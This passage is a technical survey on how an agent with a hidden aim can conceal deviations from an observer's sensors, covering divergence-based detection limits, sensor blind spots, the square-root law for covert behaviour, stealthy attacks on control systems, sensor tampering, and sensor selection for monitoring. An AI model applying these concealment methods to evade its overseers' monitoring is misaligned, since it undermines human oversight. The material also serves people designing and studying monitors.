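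An agent can avoid this race by planning from the start for an observer who knows its policy. It gives up the chance to fool a naive observer, but the observer has nothing more to learn about the policy. If the courier takes the slower route on a quarter of its trips and gets a new random goal each time, the observer can guess the goal correctly at most 75% of the time, even if it is told the true goal after every trip. If the courier keeps the same goal, the evidence adds up, and after five trips an observer who is never told the goal can guess it correctly about 90% of the time. Only a courier that takes the slower route on half of its trips reveals nothing about its goal, however many trips it makes.

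## What limits do the observer's sensors place on concealment?

The observer's sensors limit what an agent can hide, however well it plans. Depending on how the sensors turn events into reports, some changes in the agent's behaviour never show up in the sensors' reports, while others show up only after many runs.

### What a sensor leaves out

By the data processing inequality, a sensor can lose evidence against the agent but can't add any. To see why, let h be a full history of states and actions, and let O(y | h) be the probability that the sensor turns h into the reports y. The sensor works the same way whichever policy the agent follows, so O(y | h) cancels out of the likelihood ratio for anyone who sees both h and y. Such a person has exactly as much evidence as someone who sees h alone. We can also count the evidence in the reports first and then add whatever the history contributes:

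KL(histories) = KL(reports) + average of KL(histories given y),

where the average runs over the reports that the deceptive agent produces. No divergence is negative, so KL(reports) can't exceed KL(histories). If the agent reacts to the reports, h has to include them, and the inequality still holds.

In the corridor example, an observer who sees every corridor gets 0.458 nats of evidence per trip from the agent that splits its trips evenly between A and C. An observer with only the main-or-side sensor gets none of this evidence. The sensor reports "side" on half the trips, and anyone who then looked inside would find the agent in C, where an obedient agent would be on only 40% of its side-corridor trips. Finding the agent there provides log(1/0.4) = 0.916 nats of evidence, or 0.458 when averaged over all trips.

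The same limit applies to detection probabilities. Someone with the full history could run it through a copy of the sensor and apply any test the observer could use, with the same rates of false alarms and detections. So if no test of the full history with a 5% false alarm rate detects an agent more than 20% of the time, no test of the sensor's reports with that false alarm rate will either.

These statements compare the best possible tests, but an observer that sees more can still do badly if it can't process what it sees. *Application and Value of Deception*, a book chapter on deception in games, gives the example of early chess computers. They saw the whole board but searched only a limited number of moves ahead, and human players set traps beyond that limit.

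### Comparing sensors

One sensor is a garbling of a second if a fixed rule, possibly a random one, can turn the second sensor's reports into the first's. The main-or-side sensor is a garbling of a sensor that identifies the corridor, because the rule can merge "B" and "C" into "side". An observer with the better sensor could apply the rule and then use any test designed for the garbling, so every policy that evades the better sensor also evades the garbling. Fu's Lemma 2, about removing actions from the reports, is a yes-or-no version of this result.

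The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953 that one sensor is a garbling of another exactly when nobody, whatever their choices and rewards, could expect to do better with the first than with the second (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014, *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*). *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) calls this result in some sense stronger than the data processing inequality because it works in both directions. If the first sensor is not a garbling of the second, then it is better for at least one decision.

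The table shows what can happen then with two more sensors for the corridors. One is a camera that always recognises A but tells B from C correctly only 80% of the time. The other is a mat in corridor B that reports only whether the agent took B. Both deceptive policies take C on half of all trips instead of a fifth, but one replaces trips through B and the other replaces trips through A. The values are in nats per trip.

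| Sensor | Extra trips from B: (0.5, 0, 0.5) | Extra trips from A: (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every corridor | 0.458 | 0.275 |
| 80% camera | 0.136 | 0.222 |
| Main-or-side | 0 | 0.193 |
| Mat in corridor B | 0.357 | 0 |

The camera is a garbling of full sight, and the main-or-side sensor is a garbling of the camera, so for both policies the divergence falls from full sight to the camera to the main-or-side sensor. Neither the mat nor the main-or-side sensor is a garbling of the other, and each exposes a policy that the other misses completely. An agent that knows which of these two sensors the observer has can hide its extra trips by taking them from the correct corridor, but a wrong guess exposes it.

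A single score, such as how much information a sensor carries about the corridor, does not always show which sensor is better for a particular decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (2017) describes cases where one sensor carries less information than another, however often each event occurs, but is still better for some decision. That decision need not be whether to flag an agent, so a sensor that isn't a garbling of another does not necessarily expose a policy that the other misses. Bertschinger and Rauh add that for two sensors there may be no weakest sensor that is at least as good as both.

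When one sensor is almost a garbling of another, an approximate version of the rule still holds. According to *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021), Le Cam's deficiency measures how far one sensor is from being a garbling of another. Suppose a fixed procedure can imitate sensor 2 from sensor 1's reports, and for every history the imitation is wrong by at most d in the probability of any event. If a policy hides perfectly from sensor 1, then a test using sensor 2 is at most 2d more likely to flag it than to flag an obedient agent. If d = 0.01, for example, replacing sensor 1 with sensor 2 gives the observer an advantage of at most two percentage points per run.

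### Blind spots and noise

Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the agent takes corridors A, B and C. The camera's reports then have the probabilities

P("A") = a,

P("B") = 0.8b + 0.2c,

P("C") = 0.2b + 0.8c.

Under the reference policy these are 0.5, 0.28 and 0.22. To hide perfectly from the camera, the agent has to match all three, and the only solution is a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2. The agent can therefore use C only at its reference rate of 0.2, whereas the main-or-side sensor allowed 0.5.

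The policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) produces "B" with probability 0.1 and "C" with probability 0.4, so its divergence per trip is

0.1 · log(0.1/0.28) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.22) = 0.136.

An agent that wants to take C half the time can do slightly better with (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), which moves some of the extra C trips from A and has a divergence of 0.103.

Perfect concealment is possible only if the sensor has a blind spot, meaning that the agent can change its behaviour without changing the observation distribution. The main-or-side sensor has one because the agent can shift trips between B and C. The camera's noise only slows detection and creates no blind spot, because an observer can calculate how often the agent uses each corridor from the frequencies of the reports. Even a camera that was right just 51% of the time would eventually expose the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5), although evidence would build up more than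 900 times as slowly as with the 80% camera. At exactly 50% it would become a main-or-side sensor.

Some noise can't be inverted, even when each corridor produces a different distribution of camera reports. Suppose the building has a fourth corridor, D, which the reference policy never uses and which the camera reports as "B" or "C" with equal probability. An agent can take A on 50% of its trips, B on 10%, and D on 40%, and never take C. The camera reports "B" 28% of the time and "C" 22% of the time, just as it does under the reference policy, so the agent's use of D goes undetected. With only three possible reports for four corridors, the report frequencies no longer determine how often the agent takes each corridor.

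In longer tasks, histories replace corridors. The agent then needs a change in the probabilities of histories that doesn't change the reports, and a policy that can produce it.

An agent may not need a blind spot to stay concealed for a short run. On Ma and colleagues' grid, detection fell as movement became noisier, but this result was for a single run.

### How many runs it takes

For the observer's best test, the false alarm rate α and the miss rate β add up to one minus the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of reports. An observer who guesses at random has a combined error of 1. An inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber, which *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) states in this form, turns the divergence into a lower limit on the combined error.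 Over n independent runs,

α + β ≥ ½ · exp(−n · KL).

To reduce the combined error to 0.1, for example with 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the observer needs n · KL to be at least log 5, or about 1.609. For the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5), this requires at least 12 runs with the 80% camera or 4 with full sight. With the main-or-side sensor, the combined error stays at 1 no matter how many runs the observer sees.

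| Sensor | Runs required by the inequality | Runs the best test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every corridor | at least 4 | 7 |
| 80% camera | at least 12 | about 36 |
| Main-or-side | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The last column comes from calculating the best test's error rates exactly. With full sight, the observer flags the agent if it never takes B during the runs. This test never misses the deceptive agent, and it flags an obedient one with probability 0.7ⁿ, which first falls below 0.1 at seven runs. The inequality thus guarantees the agent less time than it has. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the factor ½ to about 0.69, which raises the guaranteed minimum to 5 runs with full sight and 15 with the camera.

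Pinsker's inequality, which gave the guarantee for the covert vehicle, works well when the total divergence is small. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that the inequality becomes useless once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because it then allows an error of zero. For a combined error of 0.01 with the camera, Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum of 15 runs, while Bretagnolle and Huber's gives a minimum of 29.

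All these figures assume an informed observer and an agent that never changes its policy.

### The square-root law

Against a noisy sensor, the agent can also deviate less as the record grows. Suppose it takes C on 25% of trips instead of 20%, and reduces B's share by the same five percentage points. With the 80% camera, the divergence is 0.0036 nats per trip. If the agent takes C on 30% of trips, the divergence is 0.0145 nats, about four times as much for twice the deviation. For small deviations, the evidence per trip grows with the square of the deviation.

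Suppose the agent is limited to 0.045 nats in total, which guarantees at most a 20% chance of detection by an observer with a 5% false alarm rate. It can then make about 2 extra trips through C in 100 trips, 18 in 10,000, and 175 in a million. The number of extra trips grows with the square root of the total number of trips, so their share shrinks towards zero. If the observer has only the main-or-side sensor, the agent can make 30 extra trips in every 100 indefinitely.

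Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved the same kind of law for secret radio messages. Alice sends a message to Bob while a warden, Willie, listens and tries to tell whether she is transmitting. Both Bob and Willie receive her signal with random noise added. In n uses of the channel, Alice can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping Willie's combined error as close to 1 as she likes. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either Willie almost certainly detects her as n increases or Bob can't reliably decode the message.

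If Alice transmits with power P and Willie's noise has power σ², each symbol gives him about P²/(4σ⁴) nats of evidence. To keep the total over n symbols fixed, Alice has to reduce P in proportion to 1/√n. At such low power, the bits per symbol are proportional to P, so the total bits in n symbols are proportional to √n. Bash and colleagues attribute the similar law in steganography, which hides messages in objects such as images, to the same quadratic growth of evidence.

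The law requires Alice and Bob to share a secret codebook, although Willie knows how they built it. Alice also has to know a lower limit on Willie's noise. Without one, the number of bits she can send undetected grows more slowly than √n. Willie can enforce the law by comparing the average power he receives with that of his noise alone, without knowing anything about Alice's code. But he has to know how strong his noise is. Otherwise, Alice could transmit at a constant low power, and he might mistake her signal for slightly louder noise.

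*Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) extends the law to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise. But the law does not hold for every channel. According to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a sender who hides a message in the timing of packets in a queue can maintain a constant rate if the sender and receiver share enough secret key.

The requirement that Alice communicate reliably matters most for an agent with a hidden aim. An agent content to succeed occasionally could obey in nine records out of ten and take C on every trip in the tenth. The observer would catch it almost every time it deviated, but a 20% cap on detection could still allow this strategy, and the average number of extra trips would grow in proportion to n.

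### Damage in control systems

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study how much damage an attacker can do to a machine without standing out from the noise. The attacker can replace the commands that a controller sends to the machine, but can't tamper with the sensors. The machine follows linear equations with Gaussian noise, and the controller uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a machine's state from noisy measurements. The attacker knows the equations and the original commands, but doesn't know the noise in advance.

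Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no test on the measurements can do better than guessing. They prove that this happens exactly when the KL divergence between the attacked and normal measurements is zero at all times. For other attacks, they measure stealth by a rate ε. If the divergence grows by ε nats per step, a detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level can reduce its false alarm rate no faster than about exp(−εk) over k steps.

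They measure damage by how much the attack worsens the controller's predictions of the measurements. For a machine with one measured output, the attack can at most multiply the variance of the difference between predicted and actual measurements by a factor D that satisfies

D = 2ε + 1 + log D, with D ≥ 1.

At ε = 0, D is 1 and the attack does no damage. At ε = 0.0001 the variance rises by about 2%, at 0.01 by 21%, and at 1 by 350%. When ε is small, the damage is proportional to √ε, so making the attack a hundred times harder to detect reduces the damage only about tenfold. If the total evidence over k steps is fixed, the attacker can do damage proportional to 1/√k at each step, which adds up to √k, as in the corridors and on the radio.

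Bai and colleagues also show that an attacker can reach this limit on any machine whose commands can produce every pattern of measurements. The attacker adds random disturbances so that the prediction errors look like ordinary noise, only larger. The attacker needs to know the original commands to do this, but also seeing the machine's state would not let it do more damage. For other machines, Bai and colleagues give an attack that comes close to the limit in their example but does not reach it.

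The corollary that a strictly stealthy attacker does no damage offers limited reassurance, because Bai and colleagues count damage only where it affects predicted measurements. An attack that leaves the distribution of measurements unchanged can't make them less predictable, so it counts as harmless even if it wears out a part no sensor measures. They also assume that the machine has no invariant zeros, which are features of its equations that let some hidden motions, called zero dynamics, continue without affecting the measurements. They note from earlier work that in systems without noise, an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only such motions. The result therefore covers attacks hidden by noise but excludes one of the main kinds of blind spot.

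### When more sensing doesn't help

An agent can exploit zero dynamics and merged corridors. In other cases, the person who wants secrecy controls the sensor and has to collect enough information to be useful but not enough to cause harm. *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems* (Zhang and Shell, 2018) considers a robot that tracks a panda in a reserve. Poachers can read everything the robot has ever recorded, so deleting or blurring the data afterwards doesn't help. The robot must therefore never collect enough information to locate the panda too precisely.

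Zhang and Shell model the panda as a point on a line. At each step the panda moves up to a fixed distance in either direction. The robot then chooses up to c points on the line and learns which of the resulting intervals contains the panda. It combines this reading with earlier ones to get an interval of possible positions. That interval must always be at least r_p long to protect the panda, and at most r_t long for the tracking to be useful.

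Suppose r_p is 10 metres, r_t is 12 metres, and the panda can move up to 2.5 metres either way in a step. An interval 10 to 12 metres long grows to between 15 and 17 metres. This is longer than r_t, so the robot has to divide it. If it divides the interval in two, at least one part is no longer than 8.5 metres, which is shorter than r_p, and the panda might be in that part. More dividing points only produce shorter parts, so no strategy can always satisfy both limits, however many points the sensor has.

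Extra sensing power helps when the panda moves so fast that the robot can't otherwise keep the interval short enough, but Zhang and Shell show that this benefit levels off. They consider problems in which r_p ≤ r_t and r_t is no more than the distance the panda's interval grows in one step. As c increases, the share of these problems that a robot can solve from at least some starting point approaches a limit of at most about 77%. Some of the solvable problems also depend on how much the robot knows at the start, because it can solve them only from certain interval lengths.

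This is a worst-case analysis. The panda may always move to the least convenient place, and the robot may place its dividing points wherever it likes, which no physical sensor allows. A robot that accepted a small chance of learning too much might solve more problems. The analysis shows that a better sensor can't always ensure secrecy, because the reports from successive steps combine.

### An observer who expects manipulation

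In all these cases, the observer takes its sensors' reports at face value and works out what they imply. An observer may instead suspect that the other side has arranged what it sees. Hespanha and colleagues analysed this in a game where a defender divides three units between two targets and an attacker then strikes one target. The attacker loses nothing if that target has no units, c₁ if it has one, c₂ if it has two, and 1 if it has all three. The defender can camouflage units or leave them in view, and the attacker's sensors may detect some of them.

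Suppose c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.8. If the attacker sees nothing, its best choice is to pick a target by coin toss, which loses 0.6 on average. Suppose instead that the sensors detect every unit in view and no camouflaged ones. The defender can hide two units at one target and show the third at the other. A naive attacker avoids the unit it sees, strikes the target with two hidden units and loses 0.8. An attacker that ignores its sensors and tosses the coin still loses 0.6 on average, and Hespanha and colleagues prove that it can't do better. When the defender controls everything the attacker sees, the sensors don't help an attacker who knows this.

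When sensors can sometimes see through camouflage, Hespanha and colleagues call them reliable if they are at least as likely to detect something at a target with two camouflaged units as at a target with one unit in view. Suppose they detect each camouflaged unit half the time, and so detect something at the better-defended target 75% of the time. If they detect a unit in view 60% of the time, the attacker should trust them, and its expected loss falls to 0.57. If they detect a unit in view 90% of the time, the defender can again make them worthless, so a sensor that is better at detecting exposed units can be less useful to the attacker.

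Deception also has a disadvantage for the defender, which has to split its units. With c₁ = 0.2 and c₂ = 0.6, a split protects the targets poorly, and the defender would rather put all three units in one place. The attacker's loss would be 0.5 without sensors, but is about 0.41 with the unreliable sensors, which detect exposed units 90% of the time. *Application and Value of Deception* concludes that even sensors an opponent can manipulate substantially may be worth consulting if manipulating them puts the opponent at enough of a disadvantage.

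An observer who can ignore its sensors' reports can always do at least as well as it could without sensors. This limits how much an agent can gain by manipulating the reports, because the observer loses at most the benefit of its sensors. An observer who acts on every report can end up worse off than it would be without sensors.

The limit applies to the observer's decisions, however, and ignoring a report does not expose a deceptive agent. A guard who distrusts the main-or-side sensor could lock corridor C. This would stop the deceptive agent, but it would also block an obedient agent's trips through C, which are a fifth of its total.

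## Which sensors are enough to expose a deviation?

An observer who can still choose its sensors should expect the agent to find out which ones it chose and adapt. The choice therefore involves two optimisation problems, one inside the other. For each set of sensors M that the observer can afford, the agent picks the hidden policy π that gains it the most. The observer picks the set that makes this gain smallest:

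minimise over M with cost(M) ≤ budget: [ maximise over π the agent's gain, subject to π staying hidden from M ].

"Staying hidden" can mean meeting any of the standards used so far, such as zero divergence or a detection probability of at most 20%. Here the observer searches for the best sensor layout, whereas Fu compared three given layouts on a grid.

In the corridor example, the observer expects A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent gains from every trip through C. With zero divergence as the standard, the sensors limit it as follows:

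| Sensors | Largest share of trips through C that stays hidden |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Mat in corridor B | 0.7 |
| Main-or-side | 0.5 |
| Main-or-side and a second sensor on A | 0.5 |
| Main-or-side and a sensor that separates B from C | 0.2 |
| Mat in corridor C | 0.2 |

The second sensor on A adds nothing because the observer already knows how often the agent takes A. The mat in C works as well as the best pair of sensors, but only because the observer knows that the agent wants to take C. If the agent wanted to take B instead, it could do so on 80% of its trips without changing that mat's readings. An observer who doesn't know which corridor the agent wants to take needs sensors that together distinguish all three.

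Testing sensors one at a time can also mislead the observer, because sensors that don't limit hidden deviations on their own may limit them together. In the vault example, obedient agents leave by the exit with the same number as their entrance. Suppose the agent has no memory. If the observer watches only the entrances, or only the exits, the agent can visit the vault on every run unnoticed. If the observer watches both, the agent can visit unnoticed on at most half of its runs, for example by going to the vault only from entrance 1 and always leaving it by exit 1.

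The search is also large, with about 850 million ways to choose 10 sensors out of 40. For each choice, the observer would have to solve the agent's problem, which Karabag and colleagues proved NP-hard when the observer has only a partial view. Choosing sensors within a budget is hard even without an adversary. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) considers an agent that needs the sensors itself to reach its goal quickly, and proves that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

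### Certifying a declared route

*Sensor selection for detecting deviations from a planned itinerary* (Rahmani, Shell and O'Kane, 2021) avoids the agent's optimisation problem by setting a stricter requirement for the sensors, which must expose every deviation, whatever its purpose. The agent declares an itinerary, which is a set of walks it might take. After the tour, the observer must be able to tell with certainty from the sensor record whether the agent took one of those walks.

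The environment is a graph whose nodes are regions, such as rooms, and whose edges are moves between neighbouring regions. Each move triggers a set of sensor events, which may be empty. An occupancy sensor produces one event when the agent enters its region and another when the agent leaves. A beam sensor produces an event when the agent crosses it, but doesn't show the direction. One sensor may cover several places without showing which one the agent is in. If a move triggers none of the chosen sensors, the observer receives nothing, not even a sign that time has passed.

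A set of sensors certifies the itinerary if no allowed walk gives the same record as a forbidden one. Suppose the agent makes at most one trip through the corridors and declares that it will take A or B. Beams in A and B certify this itinerary because every allowed walk triggers one of them, so an empty record proves a deviation even though C has no sensor. A beam in C alone isn't enough, because an agent that never sets out leaves the same empty record as one that takes A.

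To check a set of sensors in general, Rahmani and colleagues combine the map with a finite automaton, a machine that reads the agent's moves one by one and accepts exactly the allowed walks. Each state of the combined model records the agent's location and the automaton's current state. The combined state in which a walk ends determines whether the walk is allowed.

The algorithm then imagines two agents walking at the same time. It collects every pair of combined states that they could reach while producing the same record so far. Both begin at the start, and the algorithm adds pairs by two rules:

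- If the two agents can each make a move that triggers the same chosen sensors, both move.
- If one agent can make a move that triggers no chosen sensor, it moves alone.

When the algorithm finds no new pairs, it checks whether any pair combines an allowed ending with a forbidden one. If so, the sensors don't certify the itinerary. With only the beam in C, for example, one agent can walk down A while the other stays at the start. With n combined states there are at most n² pairs, so the check takes polynomial time.

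Finding the smallest certifying set is harder. Rahmani and colleagues prove this with a corridor that has rooms along one side. The agent declares that it will visit each room once, in order, without turning back. The observer needs every beam along the corridor to rule out turning back, and at least one occupancy sensor covering each room. Each occupancy sensor covers a particular group of rooms, so the observer has to find the fewest sensors that together cover every room. This is the set cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem, so the sensor problem is NP-complete too.

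For problems of moderate size, an integer program can find the exact minimum number of sensors. It has a yes-or-no variable for each sensor and for each pair of combined states. A pair's variable must be "yes" if two walks with the same record can reach that pair. The constraints encode the two rules and force the variable to "no" for every pair in which one state is an allowed ending and the other is a forbidden one.

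Rahmani and colleagues tried this on the floor plan of a university department with three beam sensors and four occupancy sensors:

| Declared itinerary | Fewest sensors needed |
|---|---|
| Any walk | 0 |
| No possible walk | 0 |
| Any walk that never enters room G | 1 |
| One exact route through rooms A and B to room D | impossible |
| That route, or a similar one that ends in room C | 5 |
| Back and forth along the corridor, then into room G | 4 |

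Each case took less than five seconds. The observer cannot certify the exact route to D, even with all seven sensors on, because the route to C triggers the same events. If the agent's declaration allows both routes, the observer can certify it but cannot tell which room the agent visited.

A larger example concerns eagles, which rarely fly over open water. To test whether the birds circle the Caspian Sea, ornithologists would have to buy data roaming for their tracking devices country by country. Each of the ten possible purchases acts as a sensor, and together they cover 36 of the 45 cells on the map. Six of the purchases are enough for the test. The computer took about 12 minutes to set up the integer program and less than five to solve it.

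The guarantee requires no knowledge of the agent's aim or habits, but it covers only which walks occur, not how often. If the declared itinerary is "A, B or C", an agent that takes C on every trip has kept to it. The method also assumes that sensors always respond the same way. A camera that sometimes misreports B as C or C as B can't certify a single trip, although it would expose a change in how often each walk occurs over many trips.

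### When the intruder can alter the readings

Certification also depends on each sensor event meaning what the observer thinks it means. In *Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary*, Rahmani, Ahadi and Fu start with sensors that certify the allowed walks and study an intruder who can tamper with them. One of their examples uses the floor plan of the Green Vault, a German museum, with an occupancy sensor in every room and two allowed routes for visitors. An intruder who swaps three pairs of sensors can take a third route and produce the same sensor record as an allowed one.

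The intruder makes an alteration before the tour and can't change it along the way. The alteration is a rule that replaces each event y with an event A(y), which may be y itself. Each replacement has a penalty, which is infinite if the intruder can't make it. The intruder wants to be free to take any walk on a list of forbidden walks. It looks for the alteration with the lowest penalty that makes the record of every walk on the list match the unaltered record of some allowed walk.

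The intruder can replace events but not suppress or invent them, so an extra sensor can make an attack possible. For example, if the itinerary is again "A or B" and only A and B have beams, a trip through C leaves an empty record, and the intruder has no event to alter. If the observer adds a beam in C, the intruder can replace that beam's event with one from the beam in B. (Rahmani and colleagues exclude the layout with two beams because they assume that every move triggers at least one event.) Without tampering, an extra sensor can never help the agent.

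Checking an alteration is harder than checking a set of sensors. Every forbidden walk on the list needs an allowed walk with a matching record, and this kind of comparison is PSPACE-complete in general. Rahmani and colleagues also say that finding a minimum-cost alteration is NP-hard, but their proof appears to have a gap. They give every road an allowed blue version and a forbidden red one, and claim that the intruder need only disguise the red roads in a smallest cut, a set of roads that blocks every path to the target. But the intruder's list includes paths with red roads outside the cut, and the records of those paths would still expose the intruder. The problem is probably NP-hard anyway, since checking even one alteration is so hard.

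To find the cheapest alteration, they again use an integer program. It tracks the true walk together with the set of allowed walks that could explain the altered record. That set can make the program exponentially large in the worst case. On a grid with 14 sensors and 28 events, where each replacement cost 1, the results were:

| Allowed walks | Forbidden walks to disguise | Events altered | Total computing time |
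|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 9 | 39 s |
| 18 | 2 | 17 | 43 s |
| 18 | 4 | impossible | 50 s |

The minimum cost of an attack measures how secure a sensor layout is, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the last case, no single alteration disguises all four walks, but an intruder might still succeed if they needed only one of the walks or could change the readings during the tour. In another test, the attack failed because the last move of the forbidden walk triggered one event, while every allowed walk ended with two simultaneous events. An intruder who could jam a sensor might avoid this kind of mismatch, but Rahmani and colleagues leave jamming to future work.

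The definition also covers only the intruder. After the swap in the museum, an honest visitor may leave a record that fits neither allowed route. A guard could discover the tampering by walking a known route before opening time and checking the record, so the intruder has to act before anyone else sets off the altered sensors.

*Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* extends sensor alteration to environments that involve chance. That problem is also NP-hard, and the solution again uses an integer program.

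### Revealing the goal sooner

If the agent may legitimately have any of several goals, the observer has no deviation to detect, but it may want to know the goal early enough to respond. Goal recognition design is the study of how to change an environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. In *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, Keren et al. measure the delay by worst-case distinctiveness (WCD), the largest number of steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal.

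Suppose a courier is heading for one of two offices, each six steps away. The routes share the first two steps, then continue through separate passages of three cells each, and the sixth step leads into the office. Each office has a sensor, and the courier always takes a shortest path without stopping. Adding sensors in the passages changes the WCD as follows:

| Added sensors | WCD without a clock | WCD with a clock |
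|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Second cell of one passage | 5 | 3 |
| Second cell of both passages | 3 | 3 |
| First cell of both passages | 2 | 2 |
| Every cell of both passages | 2 | 2 |

A single sensor doesn't help an observer without a clock, because a courier in the other passage leaves the same empty record as one who hasn't reached the sensor yet. An observer with a clock can infer from a missing report at step four that the courier took the other passage. Two well-placed sensors do as well as a sensor in every cell. No sensor can bring the WCD below 2, because the routes are the same for the first two steps.

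Keren et al. compute the measure by translating it into a classical planning problem, which an ordinary planner can solve. They then add sensors to lower the measure, which worked in their tests. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016) extend the framework to noisy sensors that may report the same action in different ways. They also point out that a long stretch without a revealing report gives the agent privacy.

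When an agent's moves have random outcomes, the number of steps before its goal becomes clear varies from run to run. In *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, Wayllace, Keren and colleagues therefore use the expected number of steps for the agent that stays ambiguous longest. Their observer has low-resolution sensors that cannot tell certain states apart, but it can refine a sensor to distinguish some of them.

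For example, suppose the courier's moves fail 20% of the time and leave it where it is. With sensors only at the offices, it needs 7.5 attempts on average to make six successful moves, and the last attempt reveals its goal, so the goal stays hidden for 6.5 steps on average. Adding one sensor that covers the first cell of both passages, but doesn't show which of the two cells the courier is in, leaves this average unchanged. If the observer refines the sensor to distinguish the two cells, the average falls to 2.75 steps.

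The observer can also change the environment. In an airport example, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) lower the WCD from 4 to 0 with one barrier, without lengthening the shortest path to any goal. This works only if passengers take shortest paths. If they may take up to two extra steps, the WCD is 6 with or without that barrier, and the observer needs three barriers to bring it to 0. A deceptive agent may accept a longer detour, so the observer has to decide how many extra steps to plan for.

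### Changing what counts as normal

The observer can sometimes change the expected behaviour instead of the sensors. Suppose the corridor observer has only the main-or-side sensor but can instruct obedient agents, and tells them to take A whenever they would have taken B. The reference policy becomes 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C, so the sensor should report "side" on only 20% of trips. The deceptive agent can therefore take C on at most 20% of its trips without changing the frequency of the reports. This limits its use of C as much as a sensor that separates B from C would, but obedient agents can no longer use B.

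Karabag and colleagues study this choice for a supervisor who sees every move but not the actions. The supervisor picks the reference policy R, and the agent responds with the policy Q that achieves its own task with the least divergence:

maximise over R [ minimise over Q: KL(Q ‖ R) ],

where R must achieve the supervisor's task, and Q the agent's task, with at least the required probabilities. In their small example from earlier, the prescribed action reached the agent's target one time in ten. An agent content with that success rate could simply obey. But another action also serves the supervisor and never leads to the agent's target. If the supervisor prescribes that action instead, a single success proves that the agent disobeyed.

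A stricter reference policy can make deception much easier to detect. On a 20 × 20 grid where moves go astray 30% of the time, Karabag and colleagues gave the agent a target that it had to reach with probability 0.3. The strict policy kept obedient agents close to a single path:

| Reference policy | Chance that an obedient agent reaches the agent's target | Smallest divergence for the agent | Lower limit from that chance alone |
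|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.00003 | 2.975 | 2.51 |
| Looser | 0.007 | 0.899 | 0.88 |

By the earlier conversion, a supervisor who starts out believing there is a 1% chance of deception would think it more likely than not after two runs under the strict policy and six under the looser one.

The last column uses the earlier formula for deterministic environments, with g now standing for the probability that an obedient agent reaches the target by luck. When the environment is random, the formula gives only a lower limit, but the agent comes close to it here. Most of the evidence against the agent therefore comes from how often it succeeds rather than how it reaches the target.

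This suggests a shortcut in which the supervisor chooses the reference policy that makes the agent's target least likely while still achieving its own task. A linear program can find that policy quickly. But that policy isn't always the best one, as another example from the same work shows. The agent must be certain to reach state 1 or state 2, and the only action that ensures this leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6.

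| Reference policy | State 1 | State 2 | Elsewhere | Divergence of the agent's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always α | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Always β | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| α or β with equal probability | 0.235 | 0.115 | 0.65 | 1.20 |

Always playing β makes the agent's target least likely, but always playing α exposes the agent more. This is because the agent can't avoid ending up in state 2 most of the time, and α makes that state especially rare for obedient agents.

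The table also shows why the supervisor's problem is hard. Mixing α and β is worse than playing either alone, so an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps may settle on β and never find α. A linear program can find, in polynomial time, some reference policy that achieves the supervisor's task, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Karabag and colleagues prove the NP-hardness by building an MDP whose best reference policy would reveal the answer to a set partition problem, which is to decide whether one can choose columns from a table of zeros and ones so that each row has exactly one 1 in the chosen columns.

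The practical method splits the problem into a small one for each state and repeatedly reconciles the answers. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy, or even to converge. On a 4 × 4 grid it approached a divergence of 0.150 after a few dozen rounds, and the shortcut reached the same value. At that divergence, an agent that wanted to succeed on 30% of its runs could still make about 30 runs before the supervisor's suspicion rose from 1% to 50%. When moves often go astray, the agent can pass off many deviations as accidents, even under a carefully chosen reference policy.

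The supervisor also needs to know the agent's goal. A reference policy that keeps obedient agents away from one target may send them past another, where an intruder seeking that second target could blend in.

### Masking the reports

A system owner who wants to limit what an outside observer can infer can use a mask, which blocks or changes some sensor reports before they reach the observer. A dynamic mask changes what it blocks during a run. Choosing a mask is the reverse of the sensor design problem, because the owner uses its budget to give the observer less information.

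A mask can reveal information through the reports it blocks. The courier from earlier uses the main corridor for goal 1 and a side corridor for goal 2, and both goals are equally likely. If the mask blocks only "main" reports, the observer can infer from a missing report that the courier took the main corridor. To hide the goal, the mask also has to block some "side" reports. If it blocks each kind half the time, the observer knows the goal on half the trips and has a 50% chance of guessing it on the rest, so it identifies the goal correctly on 75% of trips.

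The owner can choose the mask and the courier's policy together. Without a mask, the courier limited the observer's accuracy to the same 75% by taking the slower route on a quarter of its trips, which added an average of 15 seconds. If it does this and the mask blocks half of the reports, the observer is right only 62.5% of the time. The best combination depends on how the owner weighs masking against delay.

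A mask helps an agent pass for a normal one only if the observer already expects some reports to go missing. If the observer expects a report from every trip, a single blocked report is as suspicious as a trip through a forbidden corridor.

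## Does it help the observer to switch or hide its sensors?

The methods for computing hidden behaviour assume that the agent knows the observation function. An agent without this knowledge can still hide, but it has to hide from every sensor the observer might be using.

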